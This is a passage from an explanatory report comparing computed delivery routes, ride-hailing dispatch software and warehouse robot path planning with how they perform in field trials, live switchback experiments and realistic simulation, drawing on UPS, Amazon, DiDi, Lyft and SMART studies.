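The best known solutions used to judge a solver can also improve. KAYROS found better solutions than the previous best for all 40 problems in Blauth2024. A solver that had matched the old solutions would have appeared to have no gap from the best, although better routes existed.

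None of the learned solvers above was tested on measured traffic, so their performance in real traffic is largely unknown. In all of the tests, the van also follows the planned route, whereas real drivers often depart from it.

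## Computed delivery routes and the routes drivers take

When a driver leaves a planned route, either the plan or the driver may be at fault. A planner's best route can be slow or unusable if the planner has the wrong travel times or if its rules omit something that matters on the street. The parcel carrier UPS had both problems when it field-tested its route planner in the 2000s. In 2021 Amazon released thousands of real routes, which let researchers measure how much drivers' routes differ from the shortest ones.

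### ORION's first field tests

UPS's planner is ORION (On-Road Integrated Optimization and Navigation). *UPS Optimizes Delivery Routes* (2017), by its developers Holland, Levis and colleagues, describes how they built it. A typical UPS driver in the United States makes 140 to 160 stops a day. Before ORION, drivers roughly followed a base route, a fixed path that an industrial engineer had drawn through the area, and adapted it to the day's parcels.

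The first version of ORION looked for the cheapest order of stops that met every delivery time window, and laboratory tests indicated that it would save money. The team then took the stops from real routes, computed a new order on a tablet, and drove the new route by car to see whether a driver could follow it. If a traffic delay meant missing a time window, the tablet recomputed the rest of the route. After several months, the team concluded that drivers could not use the routes. UPS stopped the tests and gave the team 12 months to prove the concept or shut the project down.

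Some of the faults were in the map, which misplaced some customers and listed distances and travel times that differed significantly from the real ones. Others were in the software's objective. The software ignored how staff had loaded the van, and the order of stops followed no consistent pattern from day to day, so drivers needed longer to find each parcel. It also left some deliveries to businesses until late in the day, when drivers were due there to collect parcels, although those customers expected their deliveries early.

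Omitting a detail such as loading order from the model can turn a predicted saving into a loss. Suppose a new route saves 20 minutes of driving but adds 15 seconds of searching at each of 150 stops. The searching adds 37.5 minutes, so the driver finishes 17.5 minutes later than before, while the model still shows a 20-minute saving.

### Changes to the map and the rules

The team began again with a single route in Lancaster, Pennsylvania. They corrected its map and spent months building routes by hand, because UPS had few written rules for what made a route good. They eventually decided to keep each customer near their usual place in the base route. The new version minimized a broader cost:

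cost = travel + waiting + lateness + penalty for each position outside a customer's usual range

For example, if a customer had been anywhere from third to tenth on past routes, putting them fourteenth would add four penalties, but the software could still do it if the saving elsewhere was large enough. The team also added penalties for left turns and for zigzagging across busy streets, which make accidents more likely. In October 2007 they showed the result to UPS's vice president of industrial engineering, who stopped the ride halfway and asked whether the company had been rewarding drivers for doing the wrong thing all these years.

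In 2008 UPS tried the system on every route at a depot in York, Pennsylvania, with about 20 drivers. Because the test covered the whole depot, the team would notice if improving some routes made others worse. The overall result improved only after the team had corrected the company's data and the map, and trained the drivers and managers.

UPS found no commercial map that was accurate enough, so it bought one and edited it. GPS devices in the vans and in drivers' handheld computers recorded where drivers parked and where they delivered each parcel. The team first estimated that preparing one route would take 17 person-days, much of it correcting the map, and better tools reduced this to six. At that rate, preparing 55,000 routes would take about 1,300 person-years.

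Drivers also found it easier to accept routes that resembled the base route. Each driver took two simulated rides in their own van before having to follow ORION, but a small percentage of drivers and managers still disliked it.

### Savings and later use

By December 2015, ORION had saved UPS a total of $320 million, compared with an estimated total cost of $295 million to develop and deploy it. The projected savings of $300–400 million a year were for all 55,000 US drivers, whom UPS expected to reach by the end of 2016. The savings to 2015 are consistent with that projection. If drivers joined at an even rate within each year, ORION saved about $6,600 per driver per year, equivalent to $360 million a year for all 55,000.

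A UPS finance group outside the project verified these estimates. The estimates probably reflect other changes as well as better stop orders, because each depot had to check its base routes before ORION arrived, and planners later used ORION's time estimates to divide parcels between vans more accurately.

Holland and colleagues report that ORION adjusts the base route better than drivers do on average, but that some drivers can do better than ORION, which they attribute partly to gaps in their data. Transport Topics, a trade publication, reports in *UPS Routing Program ORION Helps Drivers Trim Miles, Reduce Costs* that UPS still encourages drivers to use their own judgement.

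After the rollout, UPS also planned to optimize the assignment of parcels to vans. ORION originally recomputed each route every minute during loading and stopped when the van left. It now also adjusts routes during the day, according to *UPS Orion AI*, a blog post by the routing software company NextBillion.ai. A vendor's blog is weak evidence, but better evidence of how the system has performed since 2016 is hard to find.

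### The Amazon dataset

In 2021, Amazon and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) held the Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge. Merchán, Arora and colleagues (2022) describe the data in *2021 Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge*. The data cover 9,184 routes that Amazon drivers completed in 2018 in Seattle, Los Angeles, Austin, Chicago and Boston. Entrants received 6,112 routes for training, and the organizers kept 3,072 for the final test. The average training route had 148 stops and 239 parcels and took 8.1 hours, including 3.6 hours of travel between stops.

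The dataset records real deliveries, unlike most benchmarks for learned solvers. For each route, it gives the order in which the driver visited the stops, their approximate locations, the parcels' sizes and any time windows. It also gives the average time that past trips took between each pair of stops. Amazon rated each route as high, medium or low quality, using measures of driver experience, customer satisfaction and productivity.

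Entrants had to predict the order of stops that an experienced driver had followed on a high-quality route. Amazon already had software for finding efficient routes, but drivers often departed from them. Amazon Science's announcement, *Amazon, MIT team up to add driver know-how to delivery-routing models*, attributes this to information the software lacks, such as where parking is easy to find. If a model could learn from the drivers' choices, Amazon could plan routes that drivers would be willing to follow.

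Winkenbach and Merchán (2021), in *Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge*, explain the two measures behind the score. Sequence deviation, which ranges from 0 to 1, measures how much the order of stops differs from the driver's, regardless of the distances between them. The other measure counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other, and gives more weight to changes that involve distant stops. The organizers multiplied the two measures and scaled the result, so a perfect match scored zero. Swapping two houses on the same street therefore worsened an entrant's score very little, and much less than visiting two distant neighbourhoods in the wrong order.

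### What the winning method learned about zones

*Constrained Local Search for Last-Mile Routing* (Cook, Held and Helsgaun, 2021) describes the method that won the $100,000 first prize. It compares drivers' routes with the shortest possible routes for 1,107 high-quality training routes without failed deliveries. By Amazon's table of travel times, the drivers' routes took an average of 204 minutes of travel, 12.9% more than the 181-minute average for the shortest routes.

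Amazon divides each delivery area into small zones, with an average of 20 zones per route and about seven stops in each. Drivers usually finished one zone before starting the next, whereas the shortest route often crossed back and forth between zones. Requiring the shortest route to complete zones one at a time added six minutes, so this habit explains about a quarter of the 23-minute difference.

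The order of the zones also followed a pattern. On one route, the driver visited zones A-2.1D, A-2.2D and A-2.3D, then A-2.3C, A-2.2C and A-2.1C, going along one row and back along the next. Cook and colleagues turned such patterns into rules. For each new route, they also found the past route from the same depot that shared the most zones with it, and copied parts of its zone order. Their program then made small changes to the route and kept each one only if it shortened the route without breaking more rules.

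| Computed route | Average score (0 matches the driver) |
|---|---|
| Random order | 0.915 |
| Shortest route | 0.070 |
| Shortest route that finishes each zone before the next | 0.049 |
| With zone order from a similar past route | 0.032 |
| With rules from the zone numbering as well | 0.020 |
| With the driver's actual zone order | 0.005 |

These results come from an improved version of the program, run on the training routes. The winning version scored 0.025 on the hidden routes, and the runner-up scored 0.035. The winners used 109 seconds of the 12 hours allowed for training, and their program did not use a neural network.

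Later work on the same data also relies on zones. *Predicting Drivers' Route Trajectories in Last-Mile Delivery* (2023) uses a neural network to predict the order in which drivers visit zones, then assumes they take the shortest route within each one. *An inverse mixed-integer optimization framework for learning interpretable models* (2026) finds that zone rules predict new routes substantially better than models that learn only a cost for each trip between two places.

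It is unclear how much of this comes from drivers' knowledge. Amazon gave its drivers computed routes to start from, so its software may have produced the zone order. Cook and colleagues say they can't separate the drivers' choices from the software's, because Amazon did not release the planned routes. Knowledge about a particular gate or parking space would mostly change the order of stops within a zone, which had little effect on the score. The training data also contained few repeat visits to the same street, so entrants had little chance to learn such details.

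Copying drivers also means copying their mistakes. The drivers missed 647 time windows across the 163,177 stops on these routes. When Cook and colleagues added time windows to their full set of rules to favor on-time delivery, their contest score worsened slightly, from 0.020 to 0.021. *A Bi-Objective Approach to Last-Mile Delivery Routing Considering Driver Preferences* (2024) criticizes the contest for ignoring the cost of a route, and proposes optimizing cost and similarity to drivers' routes together.

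### What drivers know that the model lacks

Hourly congestion is probably the easiest example to quantify. Amazon's table has one average time for each pair of stops. Suppose a street beside a school usually takes two minutes to drive but takes 12 when school lets out. If one past trip in ten was at that time, the average is three minutes. A planner that uses this average may send a van there as school lets out, and the drive will take nine minutes longer than planned. A driver who knows the street goes in the morning. Holland and colleagues mention that the regular pattern of UPS's old routes helped drivers avoid schools at closing time, which the first version of ORION did not take into account.

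Parking and access affect the time spent at a stop as well as the journey to it. If three buildings share one legal parking space, a driver can park once and deliver to all three on foot, even if the planned route visits another street in between. A gate that a caretaker locks at 17:00 creates a time window that no customer has entered in the system. Planners have often lacked data on individual stops. Many tools instead make blanket assumptions about parking and service times, according to *3 Questions*, an MIT Schwarzman College of Computing interview about delivery planning.

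A company can record some of what drivers know, as UPS did with its GPS data on parked vans. Only the driver knows other facts, such as that a lorry is blocking an alley this morning. People who see only the route can easily misjudge the reason for a detour. In *When Data Becomes Judgment* (2026), a study of food delivery platforms, customers who watched couriers on a map took unexplained detours as a sign of misconduct, although the courier was often adapting to an obstacle.

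### Whether departures cost time

Drivers sometimes depart from the computed route out of habit, which may slow them down. In *Human Agency in Last Mile Delivery*, Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul (2025) analysed 54,390 courier routes in Shanghai, each with 3 to 19 stops, using six months of data from the logistics company Cainiao. The data did not include planned routes, so they trained a model to predict speeds and computed the fastest order of stops.

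The couriers went to the computed next stop 47% of the time. They did so 65% of the time with two parcels left, and less than 30% of the time with 14 or more left. They strongly preferred nearby stops, even when a longer trip now would have saved time later, and tended to choose another stop if the computed one was more than about 37% further away. By the model's predictions, the median courier's route took 54% longer than the computed one.

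The routes couriers chose took a median of 51% longer than the model predicted for those routes. If the couriers had been avoiding traffic jams that the model could not predict, they should have finished faster than predicted. The researchers conclude that the couriers had no better information about traffic than the model used.

The 54% figure is probably too high, because a program searching for the fastest route tends to select trips whose times the model has underestimated. The computed routes would therefore have taken longer to drive than predicted. The 51% figure is also a poor measure of traffic, because the times include handing over the parcel and the model underestimated short trips the most. On routes with no trips under 100 metres, the excess was 37%.

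The researchers did not know what navigation tools the couriers had, and their model left out parcel loading and customers' availability. They also counted anyone with more than 11 days of work as experienced. The median excess from route choice was 54% for these couriers and 55% for newer ones, but this is weak evidence about drivers who have worked the same streets for years.

*When to Match* (2026), a paper on assigning delivery orders, cites an earlier study in which actual travel times averaged 21% more than the shortest route. Yu (2025), in a master's thesis at the Technical University of Munich, found that couriers often departed from the suggested path but that most stayed close to it. In an MIT project on a soft drink company, Li and Phillips found that drivers were more likely to depart from the plan and add distance on routes with more customers. This fits the Shanghai results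 and suggests that people find long routes hard to plan in their heads.

*Last-mile delivery route deviations dataset* (Konovalenko and Iversen, 2024) pairs planned stop sequences with the ones drivers followed in two countries, a comparison that Amazon's data did not allow. Its distances are straight lines, so researchers would need street data to work out how much each departure from the plan changed the driving distance. *Predicting Last-Mile Delivery Route Deviations Using Machine Learning* (Konovalenko, Hvattum and Iversen, 2025) used more than 20,000 past routes to predict departures, and improved accuracy by 19% over earlier methods. A company could use such predictions to find routes that need checking, but they don't show whether the driver or the plan was right.

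In the Amazon and Shanghai comparisons, nobody drove the computed routes, so their time savings are hypothetical. UPS's results are better evidence because its drivers did follow ORION's routes. They suggest that drivers' habits add time on average, but that a company can save that time only after correcting the map and the rules. A trial that randomly assigned drivers to follow the plan or their own judgement would provide clearer evidence, and Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul also recommend experiments.

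### Variable times between warehouses

A planner with the right map and objective can still make bad plans if it treats uncertain times as fixed. Mohn and Pradi's *Reliable Middle Mile for the Unreliable World* describes an MIT project with a large online retailer of furniture and home goods. The project focused on the middle mile, the transport of goods between facilities before final delivery. The retailer planned with a single forecast of how long each drive and each facility task would take.

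Suppose a truck takes four hours on half of all days and six hours on the rest, and its goods are due to leave on another truck five and a half hours after it sets off. A planner that uses the five-hour average predicts a half-hour wait. But the goods wait an hour and a half on four-hour days and miss the connection on six-hour days. If the next truck leaves a day after the one they missed, they wait 23.5 hours, and the average wait across all days is 12.5 hours.

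Mohn and Pradi replaced the single forecasts of facility work and driving times with probability distributions. Their simulation repeatedly drew a value for each uncertain time and solved the planning problem with those values. They then compared the results with the retailer's plan, which relied on the times agreed for each step in service level agreements.

On some lanes (regular connections between two facilities), simulated loads waited in the yard longer than the retailer had planned, and on others they waited less. The agreed times therefore seem to have been too optimistic for some lanes and too cautious for others, so the same safety margin everywhere would waste time on some and might still be too small for others.

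This result comes from a simulation, so it does not show that the new plans would deliver more orders on time. Mohn and Pradi note that the result depends on how accurately they estimated the distributions, and that the method may need too much computing for a large network. Distributions estimated separately for each lane would also miss delays that occur together, as in the 20-leg route.

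## Dispatch software in simulation and in live city trials

UPS restarted its tests of ORION with a single route, but a ride-hailing company can't test dispatch software on a single driver, because every ride the software assigns to that driver is one that another driver doesn't get. The software has to be tried on a whole city at once, so companies rely heavily on simulators before a live trial. DiDi, a Chinese ride-hailing company, and Lyft, an American one, have published results from live trials.

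### How the software values a driver's position

Both companies collect the open requests and free drivers every few seconds and match them as a batch. Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues (2023), in *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders*, explain the advantage of batching with an example from Lyft. Driver A is three minutes from Rider 1, and Driver B is two minutes away. A minute later, Rider 2, who is five minutes from B and ten from A, requests a car. If the software has already sent B to Rider 1, A must drive to Rider 2, and the two pickups take 12 minutes in total. If it waits for both requests, it can send A to Rider 1 and B to Rider 2, for a total of eight minutes.

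A batch match still ignores where each ride leaves the driver. To account for this, both companies use reinforcement learning, in which software learns from the rewards that follow its decisions. The software estimates the value of a place and time, meaning the amount that an available driver there can expect to earn from then on. If one driver who starts in Oakland at 7:00 goes on to earn $300 and another earns $150, the value is $225. The software then scores each possible match:

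score = fare + value at the destination on arrival − value at the driver's current place and time

Suppose a driver is downtown, where the value is $120. A $30 ride to a suburb with a value of $80 scores −$10 (30 + 80 − 120), while a $20 ride to a station with a value of $110 scores +$10 (20 + 110 − 120). The cheaper ride scores higher because the driver is more likely to find another passenger at the station. The software chooses the set of matches with the highest total score. The companies' formulas also discount later earnings and allow for cancellations.

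The software learns these values from completed trips. If the driver takes the suburban ride anyway, the fare and the destination's value add up to $110, which is $10 less than the software predicted for a driver downtown, so it lowers the downtown value by a fraction of that $10. DiDi's first versions learned from stored trips, such as a month's worth, and DiDi updated them every few days or weeks. Lyft's version updates its values continuously while dispatching.

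### Simulated and live gains

DiDi's simulator replays customers' requests from a past day and models how drivers would move and behave under a different dispatch policy. Qin, Tang and colleagues say in *Ride-hailing Order Dispatching at DiDi via Reinforcement Learning* that it was meant to capture the basic interactions between orders and drivers and rank policies, rather than reproduce the market in detail.

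One of the policies was CVNet, a neural network that estimates driver values. In the simulator, it raised drivers' total income by an average of 3–8%, depending on the city. In live trials, Qin and colleagues report gains of 0.5–2% in income and in the shares of requests answered and completed. The income gains in the three live cities were 0.7%, 0.9% and 1.7%, with margins of 0.2 to 0.5 points. The simulated and live results aren't exactly comparable, because DiDi used a simpler version of CVNet in the live trials and only two cities were in both sets of tests.

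Two later DiDi studies each give simulated and live results for the same cities. *Reinforcement Learning in the Wild* (2022) describes RLW, which updates its values every ten seconds. *GenMatch* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network that directly chooses all the matches in a batch. The two papers number their anonymous cities separately.

| System and city | Measure | Simulated change | Live change |
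|---|---|---|---|
| RLW, City I | Driver income | +4.28% ± 0.45 | +1.98% |
| | Requests completed | +3.57% ± 0.54 | +0.26% |
| | Requests answered | +7.08% ± 0.49 | +0.09% |
| RLW, City II | Driver income | +1.36% ± 0.28 | +1.26% |
| | Requests completed | +1.64% ± 0.27 | +0.68% |
| | Requests answered | +3.46% ± 1.44 | +0.53% |
| GenMatch, City III | Requests completed | +1.17% ± 0.12 | +5.37% |
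| | Value of transactions | +0.55% ± 0.03 | +4.89% |
| Lyft | Requests with no driver found | none given | −13.0% |

The simulated and live changes had the same direction, but their sizes did not always match. The income forecast for City II was close, while the simulated gain in answered requests in City I was about 80 times the live one. The RLW researchers are therefore generous when they argue that the matching direction makes their simulator fairly realistic. Part of the drop occurred because DiDi tested a limited version of RLW live, not because of the simulator. The live version left out a component that filters out matches likely to end in cancellation, since the live system had no simple way to supply the feedback that the component needs.

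The simulations also included no small cities. In the live trial, income fell by 0.7% in one of the two small cities and rose by 0.1% in the other, and the share of requests completed fell in both. The researchers suspect that sending the nearest driver already works well where drivers and requests are sparse.

GenMatch shows the opposite pattern, with live gains four to nine times the simulated ones. The simulator still ranked the options correctly. Liu and colleagues also tested a version that used only GenMatch's predictions and kept the rest of DiDi's existing system. In both the simulator and the live trial, this version completed fewer requests than full GenMatch but shortened pickups more. A simulator like this may therefore help a company choose between two designs even if it poorly forecasts the gains from either.

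Simulated gains also depend on the system used for comparison. In its own simulations, RLW completed 1.6–5.5% more requests than a policy that only minimized pickup distance. In the GenMatch simulations, it completed 0.5–0.7% fewer requests than DiDi's current system, which also predicts whether drivers will accept a request and whether the driver or rider will cancel.

The margins in the table don't include errors in the simulator. For RLW they reflect variation between three simulated days, and for GenMatch variation between five runs. The live RLW results have no margins. City I supplied 4.5 million data points, but the trial switched systems every three hours for two weeks, which gives 112 periods, or 56 for each system. All the requests in one period share the same weather and traffic, so the uncertainty depends largely on how much results vary between periods. GenMatch's live gains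 were statistically significant at the 5% level, but the paper gives no margins for them either.

Lyft's live results come from a 2021 trial that covered all its regions and lasted about a month. Rider cancellations fell by 3%, five-star ratings rose by 1%, and Lyft used internal models to estimate the extra revenue at more than $30 million a year. Azagirre and colleagues give no error margins. They also used simulators, but they considered them imperfect and a live trial essential.

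### What a replay of past orders leaves out

A log of past orders records what happened under the old policy. It can show that driver 12 accepted a request and that the passenger cancelled after seeing a long wait. It doesn't show what driver 15 would have done with the same request, because the old policy never offered it to driver 15. The simulator needs a model to estimate that, and the more a new policy's matches differ from the old ones, the more its simulated results depend on the model.

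Modelling cancellations accurately is especially important. Qin and colleagues report that passengers who cancel after being assigned a driver usually do so because the driver is too far away or will take too long to arrive. If the simulator underestimates how many passengers give up after eight minutes, it will favour policies that send drivers a long way for valuable rides. In reality, some of those drivers would arrive to find no passenger or turn back halfway, and they could not serve anyone else in the meantime.

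Replayed demand also can't respond to the new policy. Suppose 100 customers requested a ride one evening, while another 20 opened the app, saw a 15-minute wait and closed it. A better policy cuts the wait to eight minutes, and ten of those 20 now request a ride, but the simulator still replays 100 requests. The live gain will be larger than the simulated one if there are free drivers, but if every driver is busy, the extra requests make everyone wait longer and some of the gain disappears. This could help explain why live results are sometimes better and sometimes worse than simulated ones, although neither DiDi paper tests it.

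Drivers adapt too. Some go home early on a slow night, and others learn which districts the new software favours and wait there. In a simulator that models drivers from old records, they keep their old habits.

### Why splitting the drivers misleads

The usual alternative to simulation is a split trial, in which half the users get the new version and half keep the old one. The standard methods assume that one person's treatment doesn't affect anyone else (King, 2022, *Determining the best way to route drivers for ridesharing via reinforcement learning*), but in dispatch it nearly always does.

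Suppose a city has 100 orders in an hour and enough drivers to complete all of them. With the old software, two equal groups of drivers each complete 50 orders. The company then gives one group new software that claims orders faster, and that group completes 55 while the other completes 45. The trial shows a 22% advantage (55/45 = 1.22), but the city still completes 100 orders. The new software has only taken five orders from the other group, so its advantage will disappear once every driver has it.

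A split trial can also hide an improvement. Lyft's new software spreads drivers more evenly across a city, which helps riders whether or not it handles their requests. If completed rides rise from 80 to 84 in both groups of riders, the city has gained 5% but the trial shows no difference between the groups. DiDi faced the same problem, because two policies running in one city would compete for the same drivers and orders.

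### Switching a whole city back and forth

Both companies therefore used a switchback experiment, which alternates a whole city between two systems over successive periods. The method goes back to agricultural experiments in the 1930s and 1940s. In Lyft's simplified example, it works as follows:

1. Engineers divide the week into 168 one-hour periods.
2. In each city, they choose at random which system runs in the first hour and run the other in the second. They repeat the draw for each later pair of hours.
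3. In the second week, they reverse every assignment, so that each system runs once at 8:00 on a Monday, once at 9:00, and so on.
4. They discard the data from just before and just after each switch.
5. They subtract the average result under the old system from the average under the new one.

The fourth step is needed because one period's decisions affect the next, which is called carry-over. When Lyft turned on its new software, drivers were still where the old software had left them, and most measures took two to three hours to settle. After Lyft switched back, the old software started with drivers who were already well placed.

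Suppose the new system completes 106 rides an hour instead of 100 once the drivers have settled. The gain builds up evenly over the first hour after a switch and fades evenly over the first hour after the switch back. If the two systems strictly alternate for two weeks, the trial measures the following:

| Length of period | Number of periods | Gain measured from all data | Gain without each first hour | Data kept |
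|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 336 | 0 rides an hour | no data left | 0% |
| 3 hours | 112 | 4 | 6 | 67% |
| 6 hours | 56 | 5 | 6 | 83% |

With one-hour periods, the gain averages three rides an hour while the new system is on and three while it is off, so the trial shows no difference. Longer periods reduce this bias but leave fewer periods to compare. Lyft concluded that it needed periods of more than four hours, which was unusually long for the company and made each trial take much longer.

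*Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (Hu and Wager, 2022) calculates how much carry-over adds to a trial's error when it fades at a steady proportional rate. In a standard switchback, the error shrinks with the cube root of the trial's length, so halving the error takes a trial eight times as long. Without carry-over, a trial four times as long would be enough. Discarding the data from just after each switch removes nearly all of this disadvantage.

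Periods can also be too long. If carry-over lasts one minute, hour-long periods waste most of the information a trial could have collected, according to *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020). If carry-over lasts almost as long as the trial, the estimate is usually too noisy to use. Companies rarely know in advance how long carry-over will last. *Data-Driven Switchback Experiments* (2024) proposes using data from earlier trials to compare possible designs in artificial experiments before choosing one. It also identifies other experiments running in the same city at the same time as a second source of bias. *Spectral Design of Random-Duration Switchbacks* (2026) makes the chance of a switch depend on how long the current system has been running.

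DiDi's trials used periods of three hours for RLW and one hour for GenMatch, both shorter than Lyft recommends. The RLW researchers say alternating trials usually underestimate long-term effects. After DiDi launched RLW fully in one large city, they compared that city with 36 others and estimated an improvement of 5.3%. But this figure is for an undisclosed mixture of measures over a short period that began in late December, so it can't be compared directly with the 1.3% average income gain in the live trial.

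Carry-over can also exaggerate a gain. If GenMatch completes more rides in its hour by using drivers who would otherwise have been free in the next hour, the old system starts that next hour short of drivers and looks worse than it is. The published results don't show which effect was larger.

### Snowstorms and major events

A switchback experiment removes the problem of competing groups but, like a supervised pilot, covers only the weeks it runs. Suppose new software completes 2% more rides in ordinary hours and 20% fewer in snow, and snow falls in 1% of hours. A trial in ordinary weeks would show a gain of 2%. Even a year-long trial would show a gain of 1.78%, and the company would probably adopt the software without noticing the failures in snow.

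To detect differences between the two systems in snow, the company would have to analyse snowy periods separately, and a short trial has too few of them. If the systems alternate every three hours, a six-hour storm gives each system one period, perhaps one in the afternoon and the other in the evening rush. If the company kept alternating all winter and had ten full days of snow, each system would have 40 snowy periods, which might be enough to detect a large difference but not a small one. Carry-over from one period to the next would probably also last longer in snow, because each trip takes longer.

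The DiDi and Lyft gains above are averages over whatever weather occurred during the trials. Liu and colleagues found that GenMatch's gain in completed requests rose from 3.2% when demand was low to 4.1% at peak times. But a snowstorm differs from an ordinary rush hour because it can raise demand, keep drivers at home and slow every trip at once.

Lyft's closest example of a major event is New Year's Eve in Miami, when demand rose and drivers were scarce. The software's estimates of driver value rose above the previous week's and returned to normal several days later. Software that learned only from stored trips might have missed the change. Azagirre and colleagues don't report whether riders got more cars that night than they would have with the old software.

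Severe weather also affects the predicted arrival times that dispatch software uses. Qin and colleagues measured passenger experience by pickup distance rather than waiting time, partly because distance is known at the time of the match, while waiting time has to be predicted from traffic, weather and other factors. In snow, distance becomes a poor guide to waiting time, since a driver one kilometre away may be at the bottom of an uncleared hill.

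Errors in predicted driving times do the most damage when they affect some trips more than others. In Lyft's example with two drivers and two riders, the best match took eight minutes in total and the alternative took 12. If snow doubles every driving time, the totals become 16 and 24, and the same match is still best. But if snow only blocks the direct road between Driver B and Rider 2, that trip might take 15 minutes instead of five. The original match then takes 18 minutes, while the alternative still takes 12. Software using an arrival-time model with the right average delay for the whole city would still choose the wrong match.

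## Warehouse robot fleets when robots slip, stall or break down

Warehouse robots work indoors on mapped floors, so their travel times should be easier to simulate than those of drivers in a snowstorm. But hundreds of them share the same aisles, and one robot that slips or stalls can hold up many others.

### Planning paths for many robots

Planning software usually divides the floor into cells that each hold one robot. Each robot has a start and a goal, and the software has to find collision-free paths for all of them. Researchers call this multi-agent path finding, or MAPF. In the standard version, time advances in steps, and in each step a robot either moves to a neighbouring cell or waits. A plan is collision-free if no two robots occupy the same cell or swap cells in the same step. The usual score is the sum of costs, which is the total number of steps the robots take to reach their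 goals.

A robot in open space has five options at each step, so 100 robots have 5^100, or about 10^70, combinations per step. Conflict-based search finds the plan with the lowest total travel time without checking every combination. It plans each robot's shortest path separately, then looks for a collision. If two robots meet in a cell, it considers one case in which the first must avoid that cell at that moment and another in which the second must, then repeats the process for each case. In crowded spaces, the number of cases can grow exponentially.

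PIBT (priority inheritance with backtracking) is much faster but doesn't guarantee the best plan. It plans one step at a time. The robot with the highest priority chooses its next cell, and any robot in the way has to move aside, pushing others if necessary. *Scalable Iterative Multi-Agent Path Finding under Turn Constraints* (Tao, Yu and Hu, 2026) used a version of PIBT to plan paths for 1,000 robots within three seconds.

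The standard model assumes that robots can start, stop and change direction instantly and are never late. Most research on the problem also tests planners under these assumptions, according to *Lifelong Scalable Multi-Agent Realistic Testbed and A Comprehensive Study on Design Choices* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

### One late robot at a crossing

Suppose robot A is driving east and robot B is driving north, and their paths cross at cell X. The plan puts A in X at 2 seconds and B there at 4 seconds. A's wheels slip on a piece of plastic wrap, delaying it by two seconds. If neither robot adjusts for the delay, both reach X at 4 seconds and collide, although the plan was collision-free.

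One remedy is to make every robot wait until all the others have finished the current step. This is safe, but *Should I Replan?* (2026) notes that it makes the whole plan take longer. If each of 100 robots has a 1% chance of being slow in any step, the fleet has to wait for at least one slow robot in 63% of steps. The software could instead replan after every delay, but this requires too much computing for a large fleet.

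The action dependency graph, a method from 2019, keeps the order of the plan's actions but not their times. Each robot performs its own actions in sequence. If two robots pass through the same cell, the second can start to enter only after the first has reported leaving.

| | A reaches X | B reaches X |
|---|---|---|
| Original plan | 2 s | 4 s |
| A slips, both follow the clock | 4 s | 4 s (collision) |
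| A slips, robots keep the planned order | 4 s | 6 s |

Keeping the order prevents the collision but makes B two seconds late. Any robot that has to follow B through a later cell may also be late, so delays can build up across the fleet. Gaps in the plan absorb some of the delay. If B had been due in X at 10 seconds, A's slip would not have delayed it. But if A breaks down in X, B can't continue until staff remove A or the software finds B another route.

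The rule can also cause a deadlock. The standard model lets four robots in a two-by-two block each move into the next one's cell in the same step. Under the rule, each robot waits for the one ahead to leave, so none of them moves.

### Running the plans in SMART

*Advancing MAPF towards the Real World* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced SMART, an open-source testbed that runs these plans with more realistic robots. A central server converts a plan into an action dependency graph, which sets the order of actions, and sends each robot its next actions when that order allows. To prevent deadlocks like the one above, the server adds a stopping point between neighbouring cells. Each robot's controller carries out the actions and reports back to the server. A physics engine calculates the resulting movement, including acceleration and turning on the spot. SMART also simulates delays in messages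 between the server and the robots.

SMART can simulate up to 2,000 robots. On a large server, it simulated 1,000 robots in a warehouse about ten times faster than real time. An earlier tool, MRP-Bench, could not handle more than 10 robots.

In a follow-up study, *Analyzing Planner Design Trade-offs for MAPF under ADG-based Realistic Execution*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2025) used SMART to examine whether plans that look better in the standard model also finish sooner. They gave their robots a top speed of half a metre per second and a turning speed of 30° per second, so a robot needed at least two seconds to cross a one-metre cell and three seconds to turn a corner.

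With these numbers, travel time depends on a path's shape as well as its length. If a robot has to travel ten cells east and ten cells north, the standard model counts 20 steps whether it turns once or zigzags like a staircase. At top speed, the route with one turn takes 43 seconds and the staircase, with 19 turns, takes 97 seconds, not counting time lost to braking and accelerating at each corner.

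In the first experiment, the researchers used a planner that makes a quick plan and then repeatedly improves parts of it. They ran each intermediate plan in SMART on six maps. Plans with fewer total steps generally finished sooner, so the standard score is a useful guide, but some plans with the same number of steps took noticeably different amounts of time. A formula that predicted average execution time from the number of steps alone had an average error of 17.8%. Adding the number of turns reduced the error to 7.0%, and adding several other features, such as how many pairs of robots shared cells, reduced it to 3.4%.

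The researchers then compared planners that used the standard model with some that also accounted for turns and others that accounted for turns, speed and acceleration. Accounting for turns reduced average execution time by 27–33%, and adding speed and acceleration reduced it by a further 17–20%. The planners with more accurate models did better even when conflict-based search had found the best possible plan under the standard model. A company that chose its planner by step count could therefore choose one whose plans take longer to carry out.

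More accurate models also need more computing. Accounting for turns reduced the number of robots the planner could handle in 60 seconds by up to 40%. On the warehouse map, adding speed and acceleration gave little improvement over turns alone, possibly because the robots' paths shared fewer cells there. With small fleets, plans that left enough space for each robot to be a few steps late did about as well as ordinary plans, but they did much worse in crowded conditions.

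SMART's results are better evidence about turning and acceleration than about faults. When the researchers ran one 1,000-robot plan ten times, execution time averaged 612 seconds and varied by only about 0.07 seconds between runs. If robots had sometimes stalled for two minutes, the variation would have been much larger.

### New goals during operation

In a working warehouse, robots receive new goals as soon as they reach their old ones. Yan, Zhang and colleagues extended SMART into LSMART, which simulates this. The planner now works while the robots are moving, so the system has to predict where each robot will be when the next plan is ready.

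Planners with more accurate models again did better, as long as they finished in time. With more robots, they ran out of time more often, and in this experiment the whole fleet waited in place whenever that happened. The best planner for a small fleet may therefore perform worse than a simpler one when the fleet is large.

Replanning more often didn't always help either. The predicted starting positions never exactly match the robots' actual progress, and Yan and colleagues suggest that frequent replanning can let these timing errors accumulate. In one experiment, small fleets did best with short plans and frequent updates, while large fleets did best with longer plans and fewer updates.

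### Changing the order after a stoppage

If robot A stalls before it reaches the crossing, robot B could safely go first. The basic action dependency graph doesn't allow this, but newer systems can reverse the order as long as neither robot has started on the shared stretch. *From Real-Time Planning to Reliable Execution* (Cao, 2026) describes one such system, SCALE, which regularly recalculates which robot should go first at each shared stretch to minimize the total time the robots need for their next few moves.

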